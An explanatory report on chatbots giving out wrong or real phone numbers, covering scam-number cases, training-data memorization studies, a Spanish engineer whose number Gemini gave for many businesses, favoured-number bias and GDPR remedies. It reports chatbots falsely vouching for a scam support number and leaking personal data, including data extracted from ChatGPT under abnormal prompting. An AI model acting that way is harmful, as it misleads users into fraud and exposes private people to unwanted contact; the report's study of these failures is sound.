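An AI product can copy a phone number accurately and still give users the wrong one if the source page is wrong. Seer found that 59% of the sources the AI products cited were third-party sites, such as the customer service directory GetHuman. Many of these sites let users post or edit information, so scammers can add their own numbers. Seer began its study after ChatGPT gave a user a scam number for Chase Bank.

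In these cases the number's holder wants the calls, and the caller is the victim. Heise's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* describes how Dave Gaudreau, a Canadian who needed help from Facebook, asked Meta's chatbot about a number. The chatbot answered, "Yes, this phone number is a legitimate Facebook support number." The number led to fraudsters, and Facebook had no telephone support for users. Checking that the number appeared on Facebook's own site would have caught this, but checking that it appeared on some web page might not have.

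In Virgin Media O2 research released in April 2026, 13% of Britons said a search engine or AI tool had shown them a fake customer service number, and another 22% were unsure whether a number they had found online was genuine. The company did not separate AI tools from search engines, and people may misjudge which numbers were fake, so the 13% figure is weak evidence about chatbots in particular. The finding that 15% never check a number is more worrying, because a warning to verify the answer will not protect everyone.

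Checking several pages against each other is a weak defence, since a scammer can post the same number on many sites. Starting from a web address that the company has confirmed elsewhere, such as in a regulator's register or its own app, is safer. Even then, the page may have been hacked, or it may be old and list a number that now belongs to someone else. Many small businesses have no website, and their number may appear only in a directory, so an assistant that accepts only official pages would have to decline to give it.

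## Whether the numbers a model produces come from its training data

News coverage of chatbots that give out strangers' phone numbers often treats the training data as the source. Gizmodo (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, describes the assumption that anyone can request these numbers because the training data contains personal information. Experiments that test this assumption have results that seem to differ widely. In one, researchers examined outputs that seemed to contain personal data, and for 86% of them found at least some of that data in a large collection of web text. In another, fewer than 1% of the phone numbers that models listed were in their training text.

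Researchers disagree partly because they used different denominators. Some measured the share of a model's outputs that match the training data. Others picked numbers from the training data and measured how many the model could reproduce. The two results can differ enormously. If a model can reproduce only ten of the million phone numbers in its training data, and produces no other numbers, then 100% of its outputs match the training data, but it can reproduce only 0.001% of the phone numbers there. The rest of the disagreement comes from differences in the prompts, the models and how often each number appeared in the data.

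### ChatGPT in 2023

The highest figures come from an experiment on the version of ChatGPT available in 2023. Researchers put it under abnormal conditions in which it sometimes copied passages from its training data. They searched 15,000 outputs for anything that looked like personal data, including phone and fax numbers, email and street addresses, names and birthdays. They then looked up each item in nine terabytes of web text, which stood in for the training data because OpenAI had not published it. Personal data that was in this collection appeared in 16.9% of all the outputs and in 85.8% of the outputs with apparent personal data.

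Together, the two percentages imply that about one output in five contained anything resembling personal data. The 85.8% is a share of outputs, and one real item was enough for an output to count, so it isn't the chance that any one phone number was real. For example, if each output had five apparent items, each with an independent one in three chance of being real, 87% of outputs would contain at least one real item. The 85.8% also combines all kinds of personal data, so it doesn't show how phone numbers compared with the rest.

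Under more ordinary conditions, only 0.02% of the tokens that ChatGPT wrote belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the collection. The team also gave ChatGPT the openings of 1,000 long passages that it had already reproduced, and it completed 3.5% of them. A related OpenAI model with less conversational training completed 75%. Chat training seems to have hidden most of the memorized text without removing it, so a test with everyday questions gives a reasonable idea of what users will see but underestimates how much text the model has stored.

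### Asking a model to list phone numbers

Luo and colleagues tested something closer to an everyday request. They used three multilingual models trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, which let them compare the outputs with the training data. The models had 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts).

In each of 32 languages, the team asked the models to list phone numbers and added a country's dialling code to the request. They took 20,000 samples per language for phone numbers and another 20,000 for email addresses. Each sample was 256 tokens long, for a total of about 328 million tokens per model.

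| Model size (parameters) | Phone numbers found in mC4 | Share of the phone numbers written | Implied total written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 16 | 0.77% | About 2,100 |
| 1.3 billion | 2,015 | 0.23% | About 880,000 |
| 13 billion | 2,074 | 0.28% | About 740,000 |

The smallest model has the highest rate, but it wrote very few phone numbers and the rate depends on just 16 matches. The results for the two larger models are much more reliable. When they were asked for phone numbers with no other context, more than 99.7% of what they wrote was not in the training data.

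Even these low rates may overstate recall, because an invented number can match the training text by chance. Suppose mC4 contained 5 million of the 2.87 billion US numbers with a valid format. A model that picked valid US numbers uniformly at random would match the training text 0.17% of the time without remembering anything. Prefix completion would raise the rate, since published numbers cluster in the ranges the model has learned to imitate.

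None of the listed numbers were among those the same models reproduced in the completion tests. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the completions came from hints in the prompt rather than stable memory. That argument seems weak because the main completion test covered only about 50,000 phone numbers, and the largest model got 118 of them right. mC4 probably contains far more numbers, so two small sets drawn from it would rarely overlap even if both came from memory.

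*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate. The researchers tested seven older open models, all trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes emails from Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. They counted a phone number as verified only if it was one of the 27,262 that appear both in the original emails and in the Pile's copy. In one setting, they gave 5,000 prompts, many of them sentences that lead up to contact details, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It wrote an average of 939 different phone-like strings per run, of which 15, or 1.6%, were verified.

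Chance can't explain the 15 matches. If the 939 strings had fallen evenly across all valid US numbers, we would expect about 0.01 matches. Prefix completion is a more serious alternative, because a large employer has blocks of consecutive numbers. If 2,000 of the 10,000 numbers in one block appeared in the emails, a model that wrote the block's six leading digits and invented the other four would match a number in the emails one time in five. It would produce about 15 matches in 75 attempts. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge this problem for email addresses, which a model can often construct from a person's name and the company's domain. They still count the match as a leak, because the address belongs to a real person however the model arrived at it.

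The Enron list also doesn't include real numbers from elsewhere in the Pile. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 307,000 US and Canadian phone numbers, counting repeats. The share of the 939 strings that were in the training data could therefore be well above 1.6%.

### Completing a passage from the training data

For their completion test, Luo and colleagues gave the models the 100 tokens that preceded each phone number in the training data. The 13-billion-parameter model recovered 118 numbers, or 0.23%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model recovered 91, and the smallest recovered 17. Half of the numbers the largest model recovered came from French text, where many of the numbers were near duplicates of one another.

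The team's overlap score measures how much of the answer the prompt already shows. It strips everything except digits from both the prompt and the target number, and then computes

overlap = longest run of digits found in both ÷ number of digits in the target

Suppose the right answer is 202-555-0143 and the prompt mentions a fax number, 202-555-0147 (both from a block reserved for fiction). The longest shared run, 202555014, covers nine of the ten digits, so the overlap is 0.9. The model can succeed by copying those nine digits and guessing the last. If the prompt shows only the area code, the overlap is 0.3 and the model has to supply the other seven digits itself. The average overlap for the largest model's failures was 0.18, or only about two digits of an eleven-digit number.

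Luo and colleagues then recalculated the success rate using only prompts below a chosen overlap. For phone numbers, the rate fell almost to zero once they excluded prompts with high overlap. They write that phone numbers were recovered only at high overlap, but their detailed results show that the largest model reproduced one English-language number at an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number at 0.33. Those prompts supplied few of the digits, so recall is the better explanation for both. These were only two successes in about 50,000 attempts, though there could be a few more in other languages, for which the results are averaged.

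A high overlap doesn't rule out memory, since a memorized number can easily appear next to a similar fax number. The team therefore repeated the test on 16,826 passages from outside the training data. If memory made a difference, the model should have done better on passages it had seen than on unseen passages with the same overlap, but the success rates were nearly identical at every level of overlap. When the prompt showed enough of an identifier, the model could reconstruct it about as often whether or not it had seen it before. The researchers describe removing passages whose email addresses were in the training set, but they don't describe a similar check for phone numbers, so the finding is firmer for email.

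They also tried eight statistical methods for telling whether a passage containing an email address had been in the training data. Given one passage from the training data and one from elsewhere, the methods typically picked the training passage 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the same holds for phone numbers, people who find their own number in a chatbot's answer could not use these methods to establish where it came from.

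The 13.6% rate that Subramani and colleagues reported for one older open model seems to contradict all this, but phone numbers contributed little to it. They tested six sizes of the same model family:

| Model size (parameters) | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 2 (1.4%) |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 5 (3.5%) |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3 (2.1%) |
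| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3 (2.1%) |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 2 (1.4%) |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 6 (4.2%) |

The phone column combines two published rates, for numbers with and without the +1 country code. Judging by their decimals, these rates were calculated from 81 and 61 numbers respectively. Email recall rose about eightfold with model size, but the phone counts are too small to show a trend. Even the largest model's six successes out of 142 are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 9%. Email and phone results may differ partly because the Pile contains about 40 times as many email addresses as phone numbers.

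The models reproduced the area code about five times as often as the full phone number. Prefix completion would produce this pattern.

The 4.2% here is still higher than the 0.23% that Luo and colleagues found. The gap is wider for English alone, where their largest model recovered one of about 2,000 numbers. Subramani and colleagues did not exclude prompts that already showed most of the digits, so some of their six successes may be copies of a nearby number. Their models also learned mostly from English text, whereas Luo and colleagues' models divided their capacity among at least 61 languages. Repetition in the Pile may have contributed too, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters.

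### Measuring memory that doesn't show in the output

A completion test gives a model no credit for being nearly right. If the true number is the model's second choice out of a million, the test records a failure, just as it would if the model had no information at all. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a finer measure. The developer makes up a random sequence, called a canary, and inserts it into the training data. After training, the developer ranks every possible version of the sequence by how probable the model considers it. The canary's exposure is

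exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

Suppose only the last three digits of a canary are unknown, so there are 1,000 candidates. If the model ranks the true ending first, the canary's exposure is log₂ 1,000, or about 10. If the true ending ranks eighth, the exposure is about 7, and if it ranks 500th, the exposure is 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model's probabilities would need. A model that has learned nothing about the canary could rank the true ending anywhere in the list, so the typical exposure is about 1.

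In the original experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news. After training, this canary ranked first among a billion candidates, which gives an exposure of about 30. The next most likely candidates were nearly all small variations on it, such as 281265117 and 281265011, and the model gave the most likely of these about one-fifteenth of the canary's probability. If phone numbers behave the same way, a model that has imperfectly memorized a published number will tend to produce one that differs by a digit or two, and those numbers are often in use.

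Ordinary users may not see a number even if its exposure is high. In the experiment with the random number, the canary began with 2, but the most probable first digit was 0, so a model that always chose the most probable digit would have missed it. The team also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. The model gave it about 1,000 times the probability of a random phrase of the same form, but it was still a very unlikely suggestion. In another test, a canary's exposure fell from 31 to between 1 and 4 when the model was trained with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a model.

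Researchers still use the exposure measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to secret codes that its authors added to the data for fine-tuning language models. The paper notes that comparing probabilities can reveal slight memorization when the model's written answers show none, and that exposure values depend on the set of candidates.

A fair test of a real phone number compares it only with candidates that have the same prefix, because models assign higher probability to numbers with familiar area codes. A canary is random, so only its presence in the training data should make it rank unusually high. Suppose a model ranked every number in one area code above all other US numbers. An area code has about 8 million of the 2.87 billion valid numbers, so each of them would have an exposure of at least 8.5, even if it appeared nowhere in the training data. For the mobile number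 that Meta's assistant gave out as a rail helpline, the candidates would be the million numbers beginning 07812, and the highest possible exposure would be about 20.

### Prompt, model size and repetition

Makhlouf and colleagues tested each of their seven models with three kinds of prompt. Their largest model, with 6 billion parameters, produced an average of 59 verified phone numbers per run when the prompts were sentences leading up to contact details, 76 when the prompt was an email header with every field blank, and 180 when the prompt was the opening words of a real Enron email. The model reproduced more numbers when the prompt was closer to the original document, though the difference between 59 and 76 is small.

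Model size had an effect of similar strength. Within one model family, verified phone numbers with the blank header rose from 15 per run at 160 million parameters to 90 at 1.4 billion. Individual runs varied a lot, but not enough to explain the increase. Subramani and colleagues may have missed such a trend because they had only 142 phone numbers to test.

Repetition in the training data made the largest difference. The next table pools all 63 runs and counts each number once, however often the models wrote it.

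| Times the number occurs in the Pile | Enron phone numbers | Reproduced at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 564 | 8 | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 8,566 | 135 | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 4,323 | 64 | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 8,238 | 245 | 3.0% |
| 14–45 | 4,146 | 264 | 6.4% |
| 46 or more | 1,425 | 375 | 26.3% |

The shares are based on 315,000 outputs from seven models, so a single run would recover far fewer numbers. A number in an email signature can easily appear 46 times, because every reply that quotes the message repeats it.

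The share of numbers that the models reproduced stays at about 1.5% for those that occur up to five times. Most of these may be prefix completions, which don't require the model to have seen a particular number often. If the same rate applied to all 27,262 numbers, it would account for about 420 of the 1,091 that the models reproduced, and the other 670 or so would likely be recall. This division is rough because the most repeated numbers may also come from the company blocks that the models completed most often.

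The journalist Rob Price's phone number is a likely everyday example of recall. According to Futurism, Price had written roughly 300 stories that mentioned Facebook and included the number so that readers could send tips. If Meta's training data contained those stories, the number would fall well within the bottom row of the table. That may also explain why Meta AI gave Price's number when users asked for its own. The company's name, an invitation to get in touch and Price's number would have appeared together many times in the training data, and the model would then have recalled the digits correctly but attached them to the wrong owner.

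People in several South American countries contacted Price thinking he was the chatbot, and there were too many of them for this to be chance if the model were equally likely to produce any number. The model could have been repeating one invented number often, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if that number happened to be one printed in hundreds of articles about Meta's own product.

The case for recall is strong but incomplete. Price proposed the explanation himself, and Meta's spokesperson supported it only by saying that the assistant "was trained on publicly available information online". Price could not reproduce the answer, and the messages stopped after he contacted the company. Axel Springer, which owns his employer, had no agreement that allowed Meta to train on its articles. That is weak evidence against recall, because other websites may have copied the stories and developers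 can collect public pages without an agreement. Alternatively, the assistant may have found one of the articles through a web search, in which case it would still have copied the number rather than invented it.

### Live numbers outside the training data

Each experiment calls some numbers real, but the word refers to a match with a text:

| Experiment | When a number counts as real |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT under abnormal conditions, 2023 | It appears in nine terabytes of web text |
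| Luo and colleagues, list request | It appears in mC4 |
| Luo and colleagues and Subramani and colleagues, completion | It is the exact number that followed the prompt in the original document |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | It appears in both the original Enron emails and the Pile's copy |

A number can meet any of these definitions even if nobody holds it today. This is especially relevant to the Enron numbers, because the company collapsed 25 years ago and most of its staff will no longer have them.

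The opposite error, counting a number as invented when it belongs to somebody, is probably much more common. Of the 939 phone-like strings that Makhlouf and colleagues collected in an average run, 924 were not on the Enron list. If those 924 were spread evenly across the valid US format, where 16% to 36% of numbers are live, about 150 to 330 of them would belong to somebody, at least ten times the number of verified matches. The total would be higher if the model tended to produce numbers in the blocks that mobile carriers use.

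These experiments give a rough value for the collision formula's *r*, the share of outputs that a model recalls from its training data. Only the list requests and similar prompts help estimate *r*, because completion tests measure how much of the training data a model can reproduce. For the two larger multilingual models, *r* was at most about 0.3%. If 60% of recalled numbers and 36% of invented ones are live, recall would account for about 0.5% of all collisions at an *r* of 0.3%, and 2.6% at an *r* of 1.6%.

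An average of this kind is a poor measure of one person's risk. Someone whose number appears on a single web page is about as likely to get a misdirected call as anyone else with a number in the same range, but if the number appears in 300 articles on one subject, its owner may get nearly all the calls from people who ask a chatbot about that subject.

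## One Spanish mobile number given out for many businesses

In August 2026 Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, got an angry WhatsApp message from a woman who wanted a refund for an order she had placed with an online pharmacy eight days earlier. When he told her that he was a private individual, she apologized and sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's AI models, gave his mobile number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. The newspaper El País first reported the story on 20 November. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Fernando received at least eight such calls and messages between August and October.

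The businesses had no obvious connection with one another. One man wanted a used mountain bike and gave his budget and height. Callers asked about an order of mangoes in Toledo and where to take a car for cleaning. When Fernando could trace the source, it was usually Gemini Flash. The exception was ChatGPT, which had given a Russian man looking for work as a cook the number as a restaurant's, next to some text in Cyrillic.

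The mistakes also exposed private information about the people who contacted Fernando. A woman who thought she was writing to a clinic asked him about laser treatment for menopause symptoms. Her name and photo appeared with the message, and he blocked her.

Google told El País that the cause might be a hallucination, meaning that the model had made the number up. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why the model would keep making up the same number.

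### Why chance alone can't explain it

Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits, and 100 million of them begin with 6. Suppose that half of these are live and that chatbots spread their invented numbers evenly over all 100 million. People would have to call or message invented numbers about 43 million times in three months for even one of the 50 million holders to receive eight or more of those calls or messages. About a third of all holders would then have received at least one, and Spaniards would have noticed that.

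Something must therefore have made Fernando's number much more likely than others. The experts whom El País consulted disagreed about what it was.

### An old business listing

Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it plausible that the models got the number from business web pages. Rueda's *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (2026) describes step by step how a number from an old advertisement or directory ends up in a chatbot's answer. This explanation is still a guess in Fernando's case, because nobody has published a business page or old listing with his number.

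The number quite likely had an earlier holder, because carriers routinely reissue numbers. The FCC estimates that about 35 million US phone numbers are disconnected each year. In California's 657 area code, mobile carriers were holding back 189,000 numbers, compared with 4.1 million assigned. US rules let carriers hold back a former household's number for up to 90 days and a former business's for up to a year. If the pool of held-back numbers stays about the same size, customers give up roughly 4.6% of assigned numbers a year if every number is held for a full year, or 19% if every number is held for 90 days.

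At those rates, between 38% and 88% of the numbers listed on a ten-year-old web page would have changed hands or gone out of use. The true share is probably towards the lower end, because much of the turnover comes from people who change numbers frequently, and businesses try to keep the numbers they advertise. Spanish carriers may reissue numbers at a different pace.

A chatbot can find a number its owner gave up long ago. When the journalist Matt Novak asked ChatGPT for his own phone number, it gave one he had not had for years. He thinks it came from a PDF of a records request he made to a US agency in 2016 (Novak 2026, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*). ChatGPT added that it could not verify whether the number was still active.

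An old listing would explain why two companies' models gave the same number, because both companies train on large amounts of public web text. A Google search for Fernando's number found nothing, which makes it less likely that a listing is online now. It is weaker evidence against a deleted listing, because training data can contain copies of pages deleted years ago. A search for nine digits in a row may also miss a number printed with spaces.

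The variety of businesses is harder to explain. If the number had once belonged to a pharmacy, most callers should be looking for pharmacies. An earlier holder could account for the variety if it was a courier, web designer or call centre whose number appeared on many clients' sites. A model could also have learned the number as a typical Spanish business contact without learning whose it was. Meta's chatbot, which gave out the journalist Rob Price's number as its own, may likewise have linked a number it had learned to the wrong owner.

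Fernando could test the idea by asking his carrier, which may know whether a business had the number before 2021. Anyone with the number could also search for it in public archives of older web pages.

### A number that models favour

José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher at the University of Cambridge and the Polytechnic University of Valencia, offered the other explanation. The models may have generated the number without taking it from any listing, because they do not generate digits perfectly at random and some combinations keep coming up. This would explain both why the number was given for unrelated businesses and why the search found nothing.

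Models strongly favour some numbers, as GPT-4o's 42 showed. Researchers usually find these favourites by counting the answers to repeated requests. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) instead computed the probability that an open model would write each whole number in a range and then stop. Without the stop, the probability of 1 would include answers such as 17, which also start with a 1. Ansari compared 15 instruction-tuned models with their base models, and in every pair the instruction-tuned model spread its choices less evenly.

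Tuning can make a model's choices much less even. For a random number from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, would have needed to shift 13.5% of its probability to make every number equally likely. The tuned version would have needed to shift 96.6%, and it put practically all of its probability on 17 when Ansari supplied the start of its answer. Tuned models also avoided the ends of the range and almost never chose multiples of 10. The software that picks from a model's probabilities contributed little to the unevenness.

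These ranges are tiny compared with 100 million phone numbers, but longer strings are uneven too. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 1,000 "random" 16-character strings from each model, and every model used some characters significantly more often than others.

A slight preference for some digits would not be enough to cause Fernando's trouble, however. After the initial 6, a model has to generate eight more digits. If the most likely digit has a probability of 0.2 at every step, instead of 0.1, the most likely number is 256 times as likely as under an even draw, but it still appears in only about one answer in 390,000. For one number to make up 1% of answers, each of its eight digits must have a probability of about 0.56 on average. That would require a strong bias, such as one towards a whole sequence of digits.

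Claude Opus 4.6 had such a habit with passwords, but Gemini 3 Flash never repeated one in the 50 that Irregular collected from it. Its passwords did follow a few patterns, with many starting K#7v or kP9. This is only weak evidence against a favourite phone number. If one password had made up 1% of the model's answers, there would still have been a 91% chance of seeing it no more than once in 50 attempts.

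ChatGPT's involvement is the main difficulty for Hernández-Orallo's explanation, because two companies' models would have to tend to produce the same nine digits. Different models do often have the same most common answer when there are few options. Ansari tested 33 combinations of tuned model and way of asking. The most common answer was 3 in 30 of them when the range was 1 to 5, and 7 in 28 of them when it was 1 to 10. In the larger ranges, no number was the most common answer in more than 42% of combinations. Jang and colleagues found that, between 1 and 100, GPT-4o and one of five other model families gave 42 most often, while the other four gave 73, 47, 53 and 1. One of the 15 possible pairs therefore matched, or about 7%, compared with the 1% expected if every number were equally likely. Matches on a whole phone number should be much rarer.

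The Cyrillic text makes a shared favourite number even less likely, because the cook had probably asked in Russian, while most of the other contacts seem to have involved Spanish customers. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models for a random whole number from −10 to 10 in English and Chinese. One model, Kimi-K2.5, chose fairly evenly in English but gave the same number every time in Chinese. Most of the other models chose almost evenly in this test, and the researchers suggest that a larger set of options can reduce the problem for some models.

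Two models might produce the same number because it has an obvious pattern, such as consecutive digits, or because websites often print it as an example. Fernando's number is not public, so outsiders can't check it for a pattern. If websites often printed it, the web search should have found it.

Neither explanation accounts for why the contacts began in August. Fernando had had the number for about five years before the pharmacy customer wrote to him, and the contacts then became more frequent. An old listing would have been available to earlier models too. A new version of Gemini Flash, or a change in how it searched the web, could account for the timing under either explanation.

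A combination of the two seems most likely. The number probably appeared somewhere in a business context, which would explain why models from two companies produced it. Gemini Flash then seems to have given it by default when it lacked a business's real number. The case for a shared source depends heavily on the single ChatGPT episode. Without it, a tendency of Google's model alone to produce this number would explain the facts at least as well. Gemini Flash's larger share of the traced contacts may mean only that more people used it for this kind of question.

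### How one person can get a thousand calls

A collision rate can miss this kind of harm entirely. Suppose chatbots give out 100,000 invented numbers from a range of ten million, 60% of the numbers in that range are in use, and every user calls the number they are given.

If the invented numbers are spread evenly, about 60,000 calls reach somebody. Each holder has about a 1% chance of getting a call. Around 300 people get two calls, and perhaps one gets three.

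Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 are the same live number and the other 99,000 are still spread evenly. The holder of the repeated number gets 1,000 calls, and other people get about 59,400 in total.

| | Spread evenly | 1% are one live number |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that reach somebody | 60,000 | 60,400 |
| Collision rate | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Different people called | About 59,700 | About 59,100 |
| Most calls to one person | 2 or 3 | About 1,000 |

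If the repeated number belonged to nobody, the collision rate would be 59.4%. A company that tracked only this rate could not meaningfully distinguish the three outcomes, even though one of them makes somebody's phone unusable.

A default map location can bring one household repeated trouble in much the same way.

Counting repeats easily reveals the problem if the sample is large enough. A number given in 1% of answers would appear about ten times in 1,000. Before releasing a model, a developer could run this test in each language and country, with questions about many types of business.

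Changing the request or the software's settings is unlikely to stop a model from repeating an answer it strongly favours. Jang and colleagues tried feedback, examples and step-by-step instructions, but GPT-4o's answers still didn't match the probabilities they asked for. In some cases the model favoured one answer so strongly that they would have needed to set the temperature, which controls how often less likely tokens are chosen, to about 17, when the maximum allowed was 2.

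### Other cases from 2026

The case most like Fernando's is that of an anonymous Reddit user, reported in *'AI gave me your number'*, an article in The Independent (Cuthbertson, 2026). The user posted that strangers had been calling for more than a month, looking for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith, and that all of them said they had found the number through Google's AI. If the post is accurate, Google's products gave out at least two private numbers, each for unrelated businesses, which makes a leftover listing for one company a less convincing explanation in general.

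Novak recounts a case from Eileen Guo's MIT Technology Review article "AI chatbots are giving out people's real phone numbers" (13 May 2026), in which a software developer in Israel began getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. This is probably the same case as the false WhatsApp support line for PayBox. A number given out for a single company could easily come from one bad association or one recurring invented answer, whereas the model seems to have used Fernando's number as a default for any business.

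Guo's article also covers the research at the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab on using chatbots to find a named person's details. Refusing to discuss private individuals would help in those cases, but it would not have helped Fernando, because every user had asked about a business.

### Whether an invented number is personal data

Petrini said that Fernando could ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In a 2003 case about a Swedish parish volunteer's web page, the EU's Court of Justice gave a telephone number as one way to identify someone. If the models took Fernando's number from a document about him, the law clearly applies.

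A number that a model invented by chance is a harder case, because Gemini's answer was about a pharmacy, not Fernando. In 2017, in a case about a candidate's exam answers, the Court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Gemini's answer clearly affected Fernando, since it led strangers to contact him.

There is a reasonable argument against applying the law this broadly. If every live number were personal data for whoever wrote it down, the operator of a simple random-number generator would be processing the data of millions of people it could not name. In September 2025 the Court held, in a dispute involving the EU's bank resolution authority, that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal for one organization and not for another, depending on whether the organization has means of identifying the person that it is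 reasonably likely to use. Google could therefore argue that it had no such means when its model produced the number.

That defence becomes much weaker once Fernando writes to Google with his name, his number and a screenshot, because the company then knows whose number it is. Even if the GDPR did not cover the first wrong answer, there is a good case that it covers later ones.

### Accuracy, erasure and a number nobody stored

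The GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The claim that Fernando's number belonged to a pharmacy was false, even though the number itself was valid. A general warning that AI can make mistakes probably isn't enough to meet this requirement. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a taskforce of European regulators said that telling users about unreliable output was not sufficient to comply with the accuracy principle.

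People can also ask for erasure, for example when an organization has processed their data unlawfully. What the company can erase depends on where the number came from:

| Source of the number | What the company can delete | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A web page found by search | Its own search entry for the page | The page or a copy may stay online |
| Training data | The stored text | The trained model may still write the number |
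| The model's own habits | Nothing, because no record exists | The model may write the number again |

European regulators have taken different positions on whether a language model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that it does not, so rights such as erasure apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious that December, saying in an opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from it, even unintentionally, is insignificant. Neither position makes an invented number easy to erase, since there is no original to delete if Fernando's number was never in the training data. Both still leave room for a claim about the output.

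Other false answers about people have led to complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed one because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children.

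A phone number is much easier to block than a fact about a person. Ordinary software can remove spaces and the country code from every number in an answer, compare the digits with a list and block any match, without suppressing anything else about Fernando. The company would have to store his number to keep it out of answers, which may seem odd in response to an erasure request. It could store the number as a fixed code produced by a standard hash function, but this would offer little protection, because a computer can quickly try all 100 million possible numbers. Hashing with a secret key, stored separately, would be safer.

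Blocking one number doesn't stop the model from inventing others. If Google blocked only Fernando's number, the calls might go to whoever holds the model's next most likely number, just as GPT-4o gave 37 when it could not use 42. To prevent that, the chatbot would also have to say that it could not find the pharmacy's number.

A recent German case may make it harder for Google to argue that its AI answers merely pass on what others have published. The company's AI search mode had generated a false claim that a doctor in Aachen sexually harassed a secretary and received a suspended prison sentence. Fabbretti (2026), in *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito*, reports that a court held Google responsible, in the second German ruling to treat AI search answers as the company's own statements. The case concerned a serious accusation, not a phone number, so it does not decide whether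 Fernando has a right to erasure.

Getting a company to act may be harder than establishing the right. The Reddit user sent Google a formal privacy request to block the number and had received no reply when The Independent published its article. Google said that it reviews all requests and acts when it can verify that the content appeared and broke its policies. Someone like Fernando would struggle to provide that proof, because the answer appears on the caller's screen and may be different the next time anyone asks. The pharmacy customer's screenshot is therefore valuable evidence, and it would also help people in his position to ask callers what exact question they asked, which product they used and when.

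A company normally has one month to respond to a GDPR request, which it can extend by two months for complex cases. If Google or OpenAI refused or did not answer, Fernando could complain free of charge to the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority. ClearNym, a company that sells data removal services, was therefore too pessimistic about the EU when it told The Independent that victims cannot order an AI to forget their information and that there is no regulatory oversight.

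## Invented US Social Security numbers

A Social Security number has nine digits and identifies one person in the records of the Social Security Administration (SSA), the US agency that pays retirement and disability benefits. Employers report wages under it, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses it to match those wages with tax returns, and lenders use it to find a credit history. A language model can easily invent one for a sample job application or a set of test employee records. If the number belongs to a real person, that person may not find out for years, because they won't get calls as they might if their phone number had been used.

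### A worker whose second false number was real

In 2000 Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, a Mexican citizen, gave his employer a false name and birth date and a Social Security number that belonged to nobody. In 2006 he asked the employer to use his real name and handed over new forged cards. The Social Security and immigration numbers on these cards belonged to other people. The employer contacted the authorities, and prosecutors charged Flores-Figueroa with immigration offences and aggravated identity theft.

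The identity theft law adds two years in prison if someone, while committing certain other felonies and without lawful authority, "knowingly transfers, possesses, or uses ... a means of identification of another person". Flores-Figueroa argued that the government could not prove he knew the numbers were other people's. The lower courts ruled that it didn't have to, and he received a total sentence of 75 months. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the identifier belonged to another person.

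Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion relied mainly on ordinary grammar. If a bank official says that Smith knowingly transferred money to his brother's account, listeners assume Smith knew whose account it was. Likewise, "knowingly" in the statute covers everything that follows it, including "of another person".

The government replied that this reading would make part of a neighbouring terrorism provision pointless. That provision covers the use of another person's identifier "or a false identification document". The government argued that anyone who knowingly uses an identifier without authority must know that it is either someone else's or false, so Congress would not have needed to list both. Breyer answered that a worker could tell an employer a made-up Social Security number without showing any document, and the number might or might not belong to someone.

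The government's strongest argument was about harm to the victim. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* quoted an appeals court's observation that an unpaid loan damages a person's credit rating equally whether the borrower made up that person's number or stole it from a database. The department wanted the wrongdoer to bear the risk that a number was real, and warned that the opposite rule would reward people for not finding out whether it was. The Court accepted that the law was meant to protect victims, but was not convinced that Congress wanted to do so by punishing people who did not know they had a victim.

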